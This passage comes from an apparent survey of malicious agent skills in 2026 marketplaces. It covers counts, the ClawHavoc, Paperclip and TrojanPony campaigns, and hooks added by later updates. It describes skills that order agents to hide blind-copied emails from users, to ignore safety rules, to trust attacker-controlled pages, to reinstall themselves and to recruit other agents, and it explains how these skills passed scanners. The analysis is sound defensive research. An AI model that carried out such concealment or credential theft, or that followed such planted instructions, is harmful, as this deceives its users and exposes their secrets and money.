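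Skills for security testing can attack computers, but their users know this and choose the targets. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) found 80 such skills and counted them separately from malicious ones. It did count as malicious 49 skills that were openly labelled that way, for example with "stealer" in the title. The researchers suspect that people published these for testing, but a harmless-looking skill could still instruct an agent to download one.

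A publisher can also pass off a malicious skill as a security testing tool. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) describes a set of tools that offered legitimate attack simulations but could also take credentials and gain lasting, highly privileged access. Tools that do this to the person who installed them are malicious, even if they are labelled as security testing.

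Some skills request more access than they need. A skill for renaming photos might request permission to read the whole disk, which would increase the damage it could do if someone took it over. The request alone is not evidence of bad intent, and it may not even be a useful warning sign. Liu, Chen and colleagues recorded 632 harmful features in the 157 malicious skills they confirmed, and only four were excessive permissions. A malicious skill seldom needs to request extra permissions because it can already use whatever access the agent has.

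Researchers still disagree about whether individual skills are malicious. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) list moltbookagent and publish-dist among the confirmed malicious skills in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, a report from the security company Snyk. They note that moltbookagent takes no malicious action as such, but it adds hidden characters to everything the agent writes and tries to make it ignore its safety rules. *MalSkillBench* (2026) adds that a helper script rewrites the agent's prompt so that its goals include gaining influence and spreading copies. Someone who wanted a more independent agent might have agreed to some of this, though probably not to the hidden characters.

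### money-radar and letssendit

In the first half of 2026, Unit 42 found two skills on ClawHub that are useful tests of the definition of a malicious skill, because neither installed malware or stole a password.

The money-radar skill compared brokerages, banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and money-transfer services for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Before answering any financial question, the agent had to fetch a list of about 60 products from an outside website. The products had referral links for the publisher's profit, and the skill told the agent to always use those links. By editing the list, the publisher could change what every installed copy recommended.

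Ordinary comparison websites use commission links too, and anyone who opened SKILL.md could have read the instruction. Unit 42 does not show that anyone bought a worse product because of it. The case for calling the skill malicious is that users asked for advice and the agent passed on advertising as if it were expert judgement. If the agent had told them about the commissions, the skill would have been biased but not malicious. Otherwise, the publisher was exploiting their trust for money, which fits the definition, though the harm is mild and hard to measure. Unit 42 was also suspicious because the website had appeared in earlier paste-jacking campaigns, in which a page secretly changes the text that a visitor copies.

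The case against letssendit is stronger. Agents that installed this skill sent cryptocurrency to its operator's wallet to jointly launch a token called SENDIT. The token's price rose with every purchase, following a formula called a bonding curve. Once enough agents had joined, the operator bought tokens at the lowest price before giving any to the agents. The token then went on public sale, where outsiders could mistake the agents' coordinated buying for real demand.

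Suppose a token's price in dollars is the number of tokens already sold divided by 1,000. The operator buys the first 1,000 tokens for $500, and other people buy the next 1,000 for $1,500. If the operator then sells its 1,000 tokens back, the price falls along the same curve and the operator receives $1,500, a profit of $1,000. The others could now sell their tokens for only $500, so they have lost the $1,000 that the operator gained.

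Both the agents' owners and members of the public could lose money in such a scheme. Etteib and colleagues count a skill as malicious if it would harm the installing user, the user's environment or the agent's intended operation. That covers the owners but not the outside buyers, so the definition above includes harm to other people. An owner who understood the whole plan and joined anyway would be an accomplice, using letssendit as a tool for fraud much as a criminal uses an attack tool. Most owners had probably not agreed to let the operator buy first. After Unit 42 reported both skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned their publishers.

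### What malicious skills do

The most detailed study of confirmed cases is by Liu, Chen and colleagues. In January 2026, they collected 98,380 skills from SkillsMP and a similar site, skills.rest. Automated rules and a language model picked out 4,287 with suspicious patterns. The researchers ran each of these in an isolated container stocked with fake credentials, and 762 did something suspicious, such as sending the credentials to an outside address. Two researchers then reviewed all 762 and agreed that 157 were malicious. The marketplaces have since removed all 157.

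Most of these skills belong to one of two types:

- **Data thieves** (110 skills) download and run code from elsewhere, usually to collect credentials and send them to the attacker.
- **Agent hijackers** (16 skills) use written instructions to override the agent's rules. One email skill told the agent to send the attacker a blind copy of messages and not to mention this to the user. A Slack skill banned the agent from using its tool for asking the user questions.

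Another eight skills did both, and the remaining 23 fit neither type. One unusual skill sent all the agent's requests for a Claude model through the attacker's proxy, which worked like a malicious router. Someone also copied a legitimate presentation skill almost word for word and added three lines telling the agent to run a "backup" script that secretly uploaded the user's files.

The 632 harmful features average about four per skill. A skill that steals data might collect credentials, download a program, send the credentials out and tell the agent not to warn the user. Four out of five skills had at least three harmful features, which the researchers take as evidence of intent because an honest mistake rarely involves so many steps. This average includes repeated uses of the same technique, though. Running code from elsewhere appears 159 times in no more than 118 skills, so the average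 number of different techniques per skill is lower.

The researchers also point out that 58 of the skills both collected credentials and sent data out, though either action alone can be legitimate. But they compared malicious skills only with one another. To show that the combination indicates malicious intent, they would need to know how often it occurs in benign skills.

One publisher was responsible for 85 of the 157 skills (54.1%). Each of the 85 impersonated a different brand, and all contained the same 26 lines, which assured users that their credentials would never leave the machine while the skill installed code from elsewhere. At least 75 of the 110 data thieves must have come from this publisher. Without its skills, data thieves would outnumber agent hijackers by roughly two to one instead of seven to one, and the average number of harmful features would fall from 4.0 to 3.6.

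Theft is also the most common aim in other collections. Etteib and colleagues found 82 skills that hid their malicious purpose. Of these, 35 stole credentials, 34 installed malware, and 13 had rarer aims, such as reading every message the user sent or disabling the agent's sandbox.

### The published counts

Companies that sell security products made several of the best-known counts. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) covers every skill then on ClawHub, and Koi later updated the total. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?* gives a percentage for the first week of February but not the numbers behind it. ESET (2026) analysed nearly 900,000 skills from several repositories. Among the academic studies, *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers the largest collection, and *From Instructions to Exploits* gives a result for ClawHub in April.

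| Source | Date in 2026 | Marketplace | Skills examined | Malicious | Share | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | January | SkillsMP, skills.rest | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% | Ran suspicious skills, then reviewed by hand |
| Koi | Early February | ClawHub | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% | Audited all skills; a researcher validated each finding |
| Bitdefender | First week of February | ClawHub | Not given | Not given | About 17% | Company analysis; extent of hand-checking not given |
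| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3 February | Mainly ClawHub | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% | Scanned all, checked some flagged skills by hand |
| Koi | 16 February | ClawHub | Over 10,700 | 824 | Under 8% | Continued scanning |
| Wang and colleagues | About March | Seven marketplaces | 150,108 | 400 | 0.27% | Scanned all, reviewed all 620 flagged skills |
| *From Instructions to Exploits* | 20 April | ClawHub | 66,157 | 627 | 0.95% | Analysed code and text, ran suspects, then reviewed by hand |
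| ESET | March to May | "Popular repositories" | Nearly 900,000 | Over 3,000 | About 0.3% | Company's scanning technology |
| Etteib and colleagues | Day not given | LobeHub, ClawHub, skills.sh | 134,934 | 82 hidden | 0.06% | Scanned instructions, reviewed 359 flagged skills |

### Why the shares differ so much

Bulk uploading explains most of the high figures from February. Of Koi's 341 malicious skills, 335 came from the ClawHavoc campaign, which told users to install malware disguised as a required extra program. Without that campaign, the share would have been 6 in 2,522 (0.24%), close to the later academic results. Bulk uploading also raised the April figure, as two publishers accounted for 552 of the 627 malicious skills. Leaving them out reduces the share from 0.95% to 0.11%.

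One of the two, an account called hightower6eu, had published 354 malicious skills. The average ClawHub author had fewer than three skills in March, based on Li and colleagues' totals. *From Automation to Infection* (2026), by Google's malware-scanning service VirusTotal, reports 314 malicious skills from the same account when VirusTotal had analysed only about 3,000 OpenClaw skills in total. One person with an upload script could therefore raise the malicious share of a young marketplace by ten percentage points.

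The share of malicious skills also depends on when they are counted. ClawHub was small when the campaign began and nearly quadrupled in size between Koi's two counts. The number of malicious skills more than doubled over the same period, but their share fell from 11.9% to under 8% because other uploads grew faster. Later counts also miss skills that a marketplace has already deleted. By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 malicious skills from the April snapshot were still identifiable in ClawHub's records.

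The choice of marketplace makes a smaller difference. Etteib and colleagues applied one method to three marketplaces and confirmed 0.16% of skills as malicious on ClawHub, 0.08% on LobeHub and none of 2,512 on skills.sh. These figures include openly malicious skills. ClawHub's rate was double LobeHub's, which is too small a difference to explain the gap between 0.06% and 17%.

Koi and Snyk examined ClawHub within days of each other, and much of the difference between their counts comes from hand-checking. Snyk's scanner found a critical problem in 534 skills, or 13.4%, about the same share as Koi's. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at Snyk did not have time to check all the flagged skills, and reported only the 76 they had confirmed as malicious. Some of the other 458 were probably malicious too, so 76 is a minimum.

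Checking also removes false alarms. Wang and colleagues rejected 220 of their 620 flagged skills. Many of the rejected skills were harmless but contained steps that looked risky, such as installing software from a website. In Etteib and colleagues' study, the two expert reviewers still disagreed on 121 of 359 skills. If all 121 were malicious, the number of malicious skills would rise from 131 to 252, still less than 0.2% of the collection.

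The same data can give shares that differ several-fold depending on how "malicious" is defined. Etteib and colleagues put the share at 0.06% counting only hidden malicious skills, 0.10% with openly malicious ones included, and 0.16% with security-testing tools as well. ESET labelled another 25,000 skills as suspicious, and counting these as malicious would raise its share from 0.3% to about 3%. ESET's malicious category may also be broader than the academic ones, because Palmer's description of it includes tools offered openly to attackers.

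Duplicates can inflate the malicious share or hide a campaign, depending on how researchers treat them. If 20 of 100 skills are copies of one malicious skill, the malicious share is 20%, but counting that skill once reduces the share to 1 in 81, or 1.2%. Snyk's report counts a skill once however many versions it has, but counts it again if someone republishes it under another name. Wang and colleagues removed duplicates before they began. But a filter that removes only exact copies would keep all 85 brand impersonations, because each names a different company.

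The studies also overlap, so adding their totals would count many skills twice. In February, Bitdefender linked 199 skills to sakaen736jih, the other prolific publisher in the April data. The April study attributes 198 skills to the same account, and almost all of these are probably the same skills.

All the shares could be too low if many malicious skills remain undetected. Liu, Chen and colleagues examined a tenth of the suspicious skills they had not confirmed as malicious and found that 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired during the 60-second test. An appendix describes these skills as dormant malware. If that is right, and the other unconfirmed skills are similar, the true total would be about 4,000, or 4% of the collection instead of 0.16%. But a trigger that never fired is weak evidence of a harmful purpose. In addition, 605 skills had behaved suspiciously without being confirmed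 as malicious, and the researchers judged most of these to be harmless tools. The figure of 157 is a reliable minimum, and 4% is a possibility that has not been tested.

### How one percentage acquired three different counts

Several publications report that about 20% of ClawHub's skills were malicious, but their counts of malicious skills differ. Bitdefender's *OpenClaw Exploitation in Enterprise Networks* reports almost 900, or nearly 20% of the total. *SKILLLITE* (2026), citing the technology company Cisco, gives over 800, and *SkillGate* (2026) gives 1,184, both as roughly 20%. All three can be right only if they are based on different totals, of about 4,500, 4,000 and 5,900 skills respectively.

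Bitdefender's version is plausible for early February, when it put the number of skills at about 5,000. But on 16 February, Koi found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, which is less than 8%. *SKILLLITE* dates Cisco's statement to March. Wang and colleagues report that ClawHub had over 30,000 skills by then, so 800 would have been less than 3%. Writers most likely combined an early percentage with later counts.

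Snyk (2026) announced "1467 Malicious Payloads" in a headline on the day it published its report. According to the report, Snyk found security issues in 1,467 skills, but many of these issues were risky habits, and it confirmed 76 skills as malicious. Wang and colleagues later repeated the larger number as a count of malicious payloads.

### Skills, downloads and victims

A user's chance of installing a malicious skill depends on how often such skills are downloaded, as well as on what share of all skills they make up. Suppose 1% of the skills on ClawHub in June, about 650, were malicious. Together they would account for about 0.5% of all downloads if each had the median number of downloads, but 21% if they were the 650 most popular skills.

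Bulk uploads probably raise the share of skills that are malicious more than they raise the danger to users. Koi found 57 malicious skills posing as YouTube tools. Someone looking for a YouTube tool would probably install only one of them, so the extra copies mostly split the same victims rather than add new ones. They do make it more likely that a search will lead to a malicious skill.

Download counts are a better guide to exposure, but they are easy to manipulate. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that publishers can inflate them, and saw many malicious skills with significant counts before their removal. Researchers who copy a whole marketplace may also add to the counts. Comparing marketplaces is even harder. Pandey and colleagues note that SkillsMP shows stars, which people give to a code repository, while ClawHub shows downloads, and that both change daily.

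A genuine download may also do no harm. In *MalSkillBench*, 607 of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub relied on a fake prerequisite, so the attack worked only if the user or agent then installed it. Suppose such a skill has 1,000 recorded downloads, 700 by the publisher's own script and 300 by real users. If one in ten of those users installs the prerequisite, the skill has 30 victims. Another skill with only 100 downloads, all genuine, could have 100 victims if it steals credentials whenever an agent uses it and every user tries it once.

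Counting victims would require evidence from infected machines or from the attackers' servers. Investigators had such evidence for the TeamPCP thefts, but none of the counts in the table is based on any.

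## How malicious skills reach users

Before a malicious skill can harm anyone, its publisher has to get it listed, somebody has to find and trust it, and an agent or its user has to act on it. An attacker who put the same files on an ordinary website would have to attract visitors and persuade them to trust a stranger's page, whereas a marketplace already provides much of the audience and trust.

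### Publication: the ClawHavoc campaign

The best-known campaign on ClawHub began on 27 January 2026 with a skill for trading on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) describes a first wave of 28 skills over three days and a much larger wave from 31 January to 2 February.

Attackers could easily publish skills on ClawHub. According to Antiy (2026), a Chinese antivirus company, ClawHub accepted skills from anyone whose GitHub account was at least a week old. OpenSourceMalware found no evidence that ClawHub scanned submissions, although many malicious skills had harmful instructions in plain text in the first paragraph of SKILL.md. Malicious skills appeared in the same catalogue as legitimate ones.

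The attackers chose names that people were likely to search for. Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency tools, 34 Polymarket bots, 28 automatic updaters and 17 skills for Google Workspace. Another 29 imitated ClawHub's command-line tool, using variants of its name such as "clawhubb" and "cllawhub" to catch people who mistyped it. Many names were identical except for a few random characters at the end, which let one account fill a category with copies of the same skill.

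Each skill came with professional-looking documentation, often 500 to 700 lines long. Under the heading "Prerequisites", the attackers wrote that the skill would not work until users installed a helper program. Windows users had to download an archive from GitHub and open it with a password from the instructions. The password hid the malware from automatic scanners, which can't see inside a protected archive. Mac users had to copy a command from a text-sharing site into a terminal. The command displayed a harmless-looking installer address while it fetched a script from the attackers' server, and that script downloaded the malware.

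Koi identified the Mac program as Atomic Stealer, an infostealer that criminals can rent on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It takes browser and system passwords, chat sessions, keys for logging in to other computers, and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. OpenSourceMalware thought the program was probably a new strain of a different infostealer, but Antiy and VirusTotal agreed with Koi. The Windows program could also record what the user typed.

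The skills contained almost no code. When VirusTotal checked one called "Yahoo Finance", no antivirus engine flagged it, because the harmful part was a set of instructions for downloading another program. These instructions looked routine on ClawHub because many legitimate skills also needed some setup, whereas they might have made people suspicious on an unknown website.

ClawHub's operators removed skills by hand and added a reporting feature. Antiy explains that the marketplace then hid any skill reported by three different users, and that each user could have up to 20 active reports. The campaign's largest publisher, hightower6eu, had uploaded 354 skills from a single account. Hiding them all would have taken 1,062 reports from at least 54 users.

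### Reconciling the counts

Published totals for the campaign range from 341 to 1,184, and the largest does not have the latest date.

| Date in 2026 | Source | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Koi | Malicious skills among the 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 |
| 2 February | VirusTotal | Skills by hightower6eu that it had analysed so far | 314 |
| 3 February | OpenSourceMalware | Skills from seven accounts | 386 |
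| 5 February | Antiy | Malicious packages in ClawHub's history, including removed ones | 1,184 |
| 16 February | Koi | Malicious skills found as ClawHub grew to over 10,700 | 824 |

Koi's count of malicious skills rose from 341 to 824 as it continued the same search. Some of the added skills used new disguises, posing as coding agents, PDF tools and security scanners.

The best figure for the number of skills from the hightower6eu account is 354, which appears in both OpenSourceMalware's list and the April study *From Instructions to Exploits*. VirusTotal's figure of 314 was a partial count that it described as still growing. Koi counted 335 for the whole campaign and did not break that figure down by account.

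Antiy's total of 1,184 packages is harder to explain. Antiy attributes 677 packages to hightower6eu and 390 to sakaen736jih, while the April study found 354 and 198 skills from these accounts. Both of Antiy's figures are nearly double, which suggests that it counted many skills more than once, perhaps by treating each version as a separate package. Replacing them with the April figures would reduce the total to 669, close to the 627 malicious skills in the April study.

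In every count, very few accounts were responsible for the malicious skills. Antiy traced the 1,184 malicious packages it found to 12 publishers, and the top two published 90% of them.

### Being found

A marketplace gives attackers an audience that is already looking for something to install. In OpenSourceMalware's partial list of malicious skills, about 30 imitations of ClawHub's own tool had more than 3,000 downloads in total, or roughly 100 each, while about 60 YouTube skills had about 400, or roughly seven each. An official-looking name seems to have attracted more people than a popular subject, though some of these downloads may have been automated.

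A name is also a poor way to identify a skill. Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Skills Are Not Islands*, found that of 1.43 million skills SkillsMP listed on 6 June, 58.73% shared a name with at least one other skill. Skills with the same name nearly always contained different files, so a user who searches by name, or an agent told to install a skill by name alone, may have to choose between several unrelated skills.

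### The clones on skills.sh

In August, the security company Zenity disclosed a campaign on skills.sh, Vercel's marketplace. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces it to a GitHub account first active on 2 July. That day, the account copied the entire source code of Paperclip, a tool for coordinating agents, into a GitHub organisation with the same name as the real one plus "get". The copy included Paperclip's own skills, which were appearing on skills.sh by 5 July.

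The skills were harmless until 11 July, when the attacker added a setup guide to them in seven places. The guide instructed the agent to download a program from the attacker's server, run it and delete it. The program searched more than 100 locations for cloud credentials, login keys and other secrets, and sent what it found to the attacker. The listings kept their names and install counts.

The malicious skills stayed on skills.sh for 22 days. The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI, the Python package index. Researchers spotted one within two hours and the other within an hour, but both still recorded downloads until 26 July. Nobody seems to have reported the skills until Zenity found them on 1 August. Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

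By then, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the Paperclip family. Vercel does not limit the count to one per user, so a developer who installed one skill on three computers could add three, and an automated system that rebuilt its workspace every night could add one each time.

The total of 1.7 million installs also combines several skills from one repository, many of which refer to one another. Zenity saw counts of nearly 300,000 for individual skills. If users generally installed all six trending skills together, the total would be only about 283,000 installations of the set. Zenity does not know how many different people made these installs.

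An installation did not necessarily lead to a theft either. The agent normally opened the setup guide only when it had to install or start Paperclip, so someone already running it might never have triggered the attack. But most of the installs probably came after the skills turned malicious. A list of the day's trending skills on 11 July showed 46,600 installs for the six skills combined, less than 3% of the eventual total.

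### Being trusted

Marketplaces display signals that help users choose between skills, and attackers have benefited from all the common ones.

A high download count can make a malicious skill look safe, because it suggests that many people have tried the skill without trouble. OpenSourceMalware found that hightower6eu's skills had almost 7,000 downloads and were among the most downloaded on ClawHub. The count on the Paperclip clones also misled users, because it included installs of the harmless version. One clone showed 2,264 installs three days after the attacker copied the code, a surprisingly high number for an unknown publisher. Zenity does not say whether the attacker inflated it.

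Rankings have the same weakness. On the day the attacker altered the Paperclip clones, they ranked eighth among skills trending over the past 24 hours. The ranking was based on installs, so it was not separate evidence of quality. It could also bring in new users, whose installs would help keep the skills on the list.

Familiar names are easy to imitate. The Paperclip clones relied on a small change to an organisation's name. Underhill (2026), in *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks*, reports a related risk, in which someone claims the publisher prefix users would associate with a known organisation. Checking the name carefully helps against both, but not if an attacker has taken over the real account. In a campaign called TrojanPony, an attacker used a stolen token to put malware in 20 of one developer's real repositories, including one with 3,300 stars (GitHub's equivalent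 of likes).

TrojanPony also shows how a "pass" label can mislead users. Since July, the attacker had been publishing supposedly improved versions of popular skills for coding agents. ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that the company AIR Security found one still listed on skills.sh in November, with three independent security audits all marked PASS, although the skill installed an infostealer. Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* also reports the three passed scans.

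Scanners had already failed in June, when AIR got a harmless fake skill past several of them and reported that it reached 26,000 agents, according to *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026). ClawHub added scanning by VirusTotal and its own ClawScan after the February campaigns, but Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that neither had blocked.

Some signals are meant for the agent. The Paperclip clones included claims that the attacker's copy was the "only supported" way to install the program and that skills.sh was the "source of truth" for skills, along with a warning to agents against the genuine package. These statements required no fake downloads or labels, because the agent read them as part of its instructions.

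### From installation to theft

On an ordinary website, an attacker has to persuade each visitor to run something, but an installed skill can wait for a suitable task. How much the user or agent still has to do varies between skills:

| Skill or campaign | What starts the harmful step |
|---|---|
| ClawHavoc | Someone installs the false prerequisite |
| rankaj | The agent uses the skill to get a weather report |
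| better-polymarket | The agent runs the skill's script, even just to read its help message |
| Paperclip clones | The agent follows the setup guide |
| ponytail-improved (TrojanPony) | The user installs the skill |

The rankaj skill fetched the weather, but it also read the file where OpenClaw users often keep their keys for model providers and sent those keys to an outside address together with the weather data. The better-polymarket skill had more than 460 lines of working code for looking up betting odds. A command hidden among those lines opened a connection to the attacker's computer, through which the attacker could control the user's machine. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) explains that a function called "warmup" triggered this command before the script had read the user's request.

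Agents load skills in stages, and the Paperclip clones used this to hide the harmful step. Their main files described ordinary tasks, and the malicious command was in a separate guide that the agent would open only if it needed to set up Paperclip. Some of the skills didn't contain the command. They sent the agent to the main Paperclip skill, which sent it to the guide, so anyone who reviewed only the first skill would have seen nothing dangerous.

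The attacker's copy of Paperclip could also start the theft without the agent running the guide's command. From 6 July, before the guide existed, it could run malicious code when someone listed or created a company in it. From 30 July, installing the copy ran malicious code.

TrojanPony's skills came with a renamed copy of the genuine, digitally signed updater for the text editor Notepad++. Like many Windows programs, the updater loads a library (a file of shared code) from its own folder. The attacker had put a malicious library there, so a program with a valid signature started the malware. One of the campaign's skills, agents-council, ran the updater every time the agent used the skill.

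### Skills that rely on other skills

The Paperclip clones depend on one another, which is common among honest skills too. For example, a skill for investigating security alerts might tell the agent to use another skill to write a detection rule. Skill authors seldom declare these links, so Jia and colleagues built a tool to find them. On 500 hand-labelled skills, it found 98% of the links between skills, and 95% of those it reported were correct.

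In a study of 1.43 million skills, 8.92% relied directly on at least one other skill, 15.48% on a software package and 22.25% on an outside service. Links between skills were concentrated, with the 20 most used skills receiving 14.12% of them. On a scale from 0 (all skills receive equal numbers of links) to 1 (a single skill receives them all), skills scored 0.925, compared with 0.87 for the package registry npm, whose packages rely heavily on a few others. An attacker who altered one of the most used skills could therefore influence many others without changing their files.

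A skill can also depend on many components that it doesn't name. A skill for designing websites in the style of Windows 95 named only three other skills and no packages, but following every link from those three reached 1,938 components, including 1,754 packages. This is an extreme case, since the median skill in the study had only half as many indirect dependencies as direct ones. But about 30% of the skills with dependencies led to groups of skills that referred back to one another, so a reviewer would have to check each group as a whole. The largest group in the study had 140 skills about storing bitcoin.

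So far, there is little evidence that known malicious skills have spread far through dependencies. Jia and colleagues found 194 skills connected to a publicly reported malicious skill. Only 26 of these, less than 0.002% of all the skills they examined, were connected solely through a dependency. They confirmed some cases by hand, including copies of clawhub1, one of ClawHavoc's imitations of the ClawHub tool. Links to risky-looking instructions were far more common, but the researchers treat those as reasons for review, not as confirmed attacks.

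Several malicious skills may also rely on the same file outside the marketplace. In ClawHavoc's second wave, 341 skills directed Windows users to the same download on GitHub, according to OpenSourceMalware. By replacing that one file, the attackers could have delivered new malware through all 341 skills without editing any of them. Removing the file would also have disabled the Windows attack in every skill. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills use external websites to hide in plain sight* describes a similar group of 40 skills from two accounts that all sent users to one malicious website.

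### Copies that survive a removal

Skill files are easy to copy, so removing one listing may leave many other copies available. In early February, most of the ClawHavoc skills were still in OpenClaw's public GitHub archive of ClawHub, even though ClawHub had deleted several of the accounts behind them. SkillsMP builds its index from public GitHub files, so a skill that another marketplace has banned can appear there without the attacker doing anything. The copies of clawhub1 that Jia and colleagues found in June were in a third party's skill collection, where other skills in the collection could rely on them.

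TrojanPony's original account was also gone by the time AIR published its findings, but AIR counted 487 public repositories that carried the malware. Of these, 413 were forks, copies that GitHub users make with a single click. The attacker used bots to make some of the forks, so fewer than 413 people chose to copy the malware. Zenity warned that the Paperclip instructions, too, might remain in other repositories and on users' machines.

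Some skills are designed to keep influencing an agent after the user deletes them. VirusTotal describes devinism, a skill promoted as the first AI religion. Its installer adds instructions to two files that OpenClaw reads whenever the agent runs, so the agent still follows them after the skill's folder is gone. devinism is presented as benign, but an attacker could use the same method to tell an agent to run commands without asking. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reports that Zenity found a skill that told the agent to reinstall it after deletion.

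### Skills that ask agents to pass them on

VirusTotal's clearest example of a skill designed to spread itself is wake-up, published by cgallic. It invites agents to join a "collective consciousness" and instructs them to recruit others. New members give the name of the agent that referred them when they register, and the skill's server counts these "infections". The skill also schedules a task that makes the agent contact the server every four hours to upload text and collect new instructions.

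How far such a skill spreads by itself depends on how many new agents each member recruits. If each member recommends the skill to 20 other agents and 3% of them install it, each member recruits 0.6 new members on average, and 100 initial installations would grow to about 250 before the spread stopped. If 6% installed it, each member would recruit 1.2, and the skill could keep spreading until there were no agents left to recruit. A marketplace could interrupt the spread by deleting the listing, but only if new members had to get the skill there.

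VirusTotal thought wake-up was probably an art project or social experiment and did not report how many agents had joined. The skill shows that someone has built and published the mechanism, but not that it has worked on a large scale.

The TrojanPony attacker used stolen credentials to spread malware to 20 repositories. The attacker also added an automated task that sent the repositories' stored secrets to a Telegram chat. Those secrets could give the attacker access to more projects without any agent recommending a skill.

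## Skills that change after they have been reviewed

The Paperclip clones were harmless when they first appeared on skills.sh, so a reviewer would have been right to approve them that week. But a review covers only the files as they were at the time. The agent later acts on whatever files are then on its machine, and on anything else it reads by following the instructions in them. Programmers call this a gap between time of check and time of use, and it can make a correct review useless.

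A skill's behaviour can change after review in three ways. The publisher, or someone who has taken over the publisher's account, can release a new version. A web page that the skill tells the agent to follow can change, even if the skill itself stays the same. Or the program that installs the skill can deliver files other than the ones the reviewer approved.

### New versions

Much of the research on updates concerns plugins, which are packages for coding agents that can combine skills with other components. The software company Red Hat (2026) warns that updates to Claude Code plugins come with no version pinning and no fingerprint of their contents. A user who reinstalls a plugin gets whatever the publisher's repository holds at that moment.

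FAUN.dev's *Skill Issues* summarises Orca Security's findings about a marketplace for coding-agent skills. The marketplace scanned a skill when its publisher created it and again when it reached certain popularity levels, so changes made between scans could reach users before being scanned. Users could update all their skills at once without reviewing each one. A skill could also override another with the same name without alerting the user.

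An update can add powers that the first version lacked. Li, Zhang and colleagues studied this with hooks in *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (2026). Hooks are settings that make an agent program run a command whenever a certain event happens, such as the start of a session or an edit to a file. Developers use them for jobs like keeping logs or enforcing a company's rules. The program runs the command without going through the model, usually with the user's permissions.

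In the attack the researchers studied, an attacker publishes a harmless plugin with a name and description that match many searches. Once people have installed it, the attacker releases an update that adds or changes a hook. The attacker can't force anyone to install the plugin and has to wait for the event that triggers the hook. The researchers built a tool that carried out the attack with ten aims, such as stealing credentials or using the victim's computing power. They tested it on seven agent programs, including Claude Code, OpenClaw, Codex and Hermes, in 25 combinations with five models.

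The attacks produced their full intended effect in 77.0% of 1,000 runs, and in 92.5% of the runs on Hermes. The models blocked none of them, because the programs ran the hooks without involving the models. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore does nothing against a malicious hook. In one demonstration, Claude Code loaded three new hooks from an update to a trusted plugin without telling the user or asking for confirmation.

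The 77.0% applies only after a user has installed the plugin and received the update. The researchers did not measure how often either happens, so the figure does not estimate how many users an attacker would reach. When they tested security tools on the altered files, Microsoft Defender caught none. Three static defences, which inspect files without running them, together missed 47.5%, although one had rules written specifically for hooks.

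### Outside content

A skill's behaviour can also change while its files stay the same. For example, the publisher of money-radar could change what agents recommended by editing a list on a website.

The security company AIR tested how far such a skill could spread in an experiment published on 22 June 2026. Its researchers wrote brand-landingpage, a skill that interviewed users about their brand and then built them a landing page with Stitch, Google's design tool. They got it into a popular marketplace and advertised it on Instagram. The skill sent agents to a documentation page that AIR controlled, and AIR changed that page after scanners had approved the skill. The changed page was harmless by design and, as Constantin reports, collected only the user's email address.

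Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, went through the file and found no malicious line in it. Its setup instructions all had ordinary reasons behind them:

- The agent should treat the online documentation as the "ground truth". Stitch's software kit was new and still changing, so a model's memory of it might be out of date.
- It should install the kit if it was missing. The skill couldn't build anything without it.
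- It should handle the setup without bothering the user, who presumably wanted a landing page and not a lesson in installing software.
- It should never display the user's key. This is standard advice for secrets, though it also keeps some of the agent's activity out of sight.

An honest author could have written each of these sentences. Together, they instructed the agent to fetch a page, trust it and install what it specified, all without involving the user. The only thing wrong was the address, which contained the product's name but belonged to AIR instead of Google. It appeared in a list of links at the end of the file, far from the instructions that relied on it, and a reader who didn't know Stitch's real address had little reason to suspect it.

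Hoppe argues that the usual scanners could not have caught the attack. This is true of scanners that look for harmful text, because there was none. A scanner that compared each link with the named company's known addresses might have flagged the skill, but it would also have flagged many legitimate skills that link to independent tutorials.

Hoppe confirmed what the file said, found it still on GitHub on 23 September, and traced the request to add it to a public collection and the review that followed. AIR is the only source for the claims that preparing the skill took less than an hour, that every scanner it tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, marked the skill safe, and that the skill reached about 26,000 agents. The scanner result is plausible, because Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) reports that its researchers got malicious skills past Cisco's scanner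 and several others.

Nobody outside AIR has confirmed the figure of 26,000 agents, which presumably comes from AIR's own records of the page. AIR says it "seized control" of these agents, but the data it reports collecting was email addresses. It could have put more dangerous instructions on the page, though some agents might have refused a more suspicious request or asked their users about it. AIR also has a commercial interest in the result, since its product is a firewall that checks skills, plugins and MCP servers, according to Townsend (2026), *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*.

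An honest publisher can create the same opening by linking to something and then losing track of it. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air*, written by an investor in AIR, describes a second AIR project that found 925 live skills drawing software or prompts from dead links. AIR registered those links and could then decide what the skills received. The reported total was 134,000 affected agents, or about 145 per skill. An attacker using this method doesn't need to write, advertise or change a skill, because other people have already made it popular.

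### Installers that deliver the wrong files

A company might review one version of a plugin and pin it so that all its staff get the files it approved. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* describes a flaw that defeated this precaution in four coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. AIR found the flaw in May 2026, told the four companies in June and published its account on 17 September.

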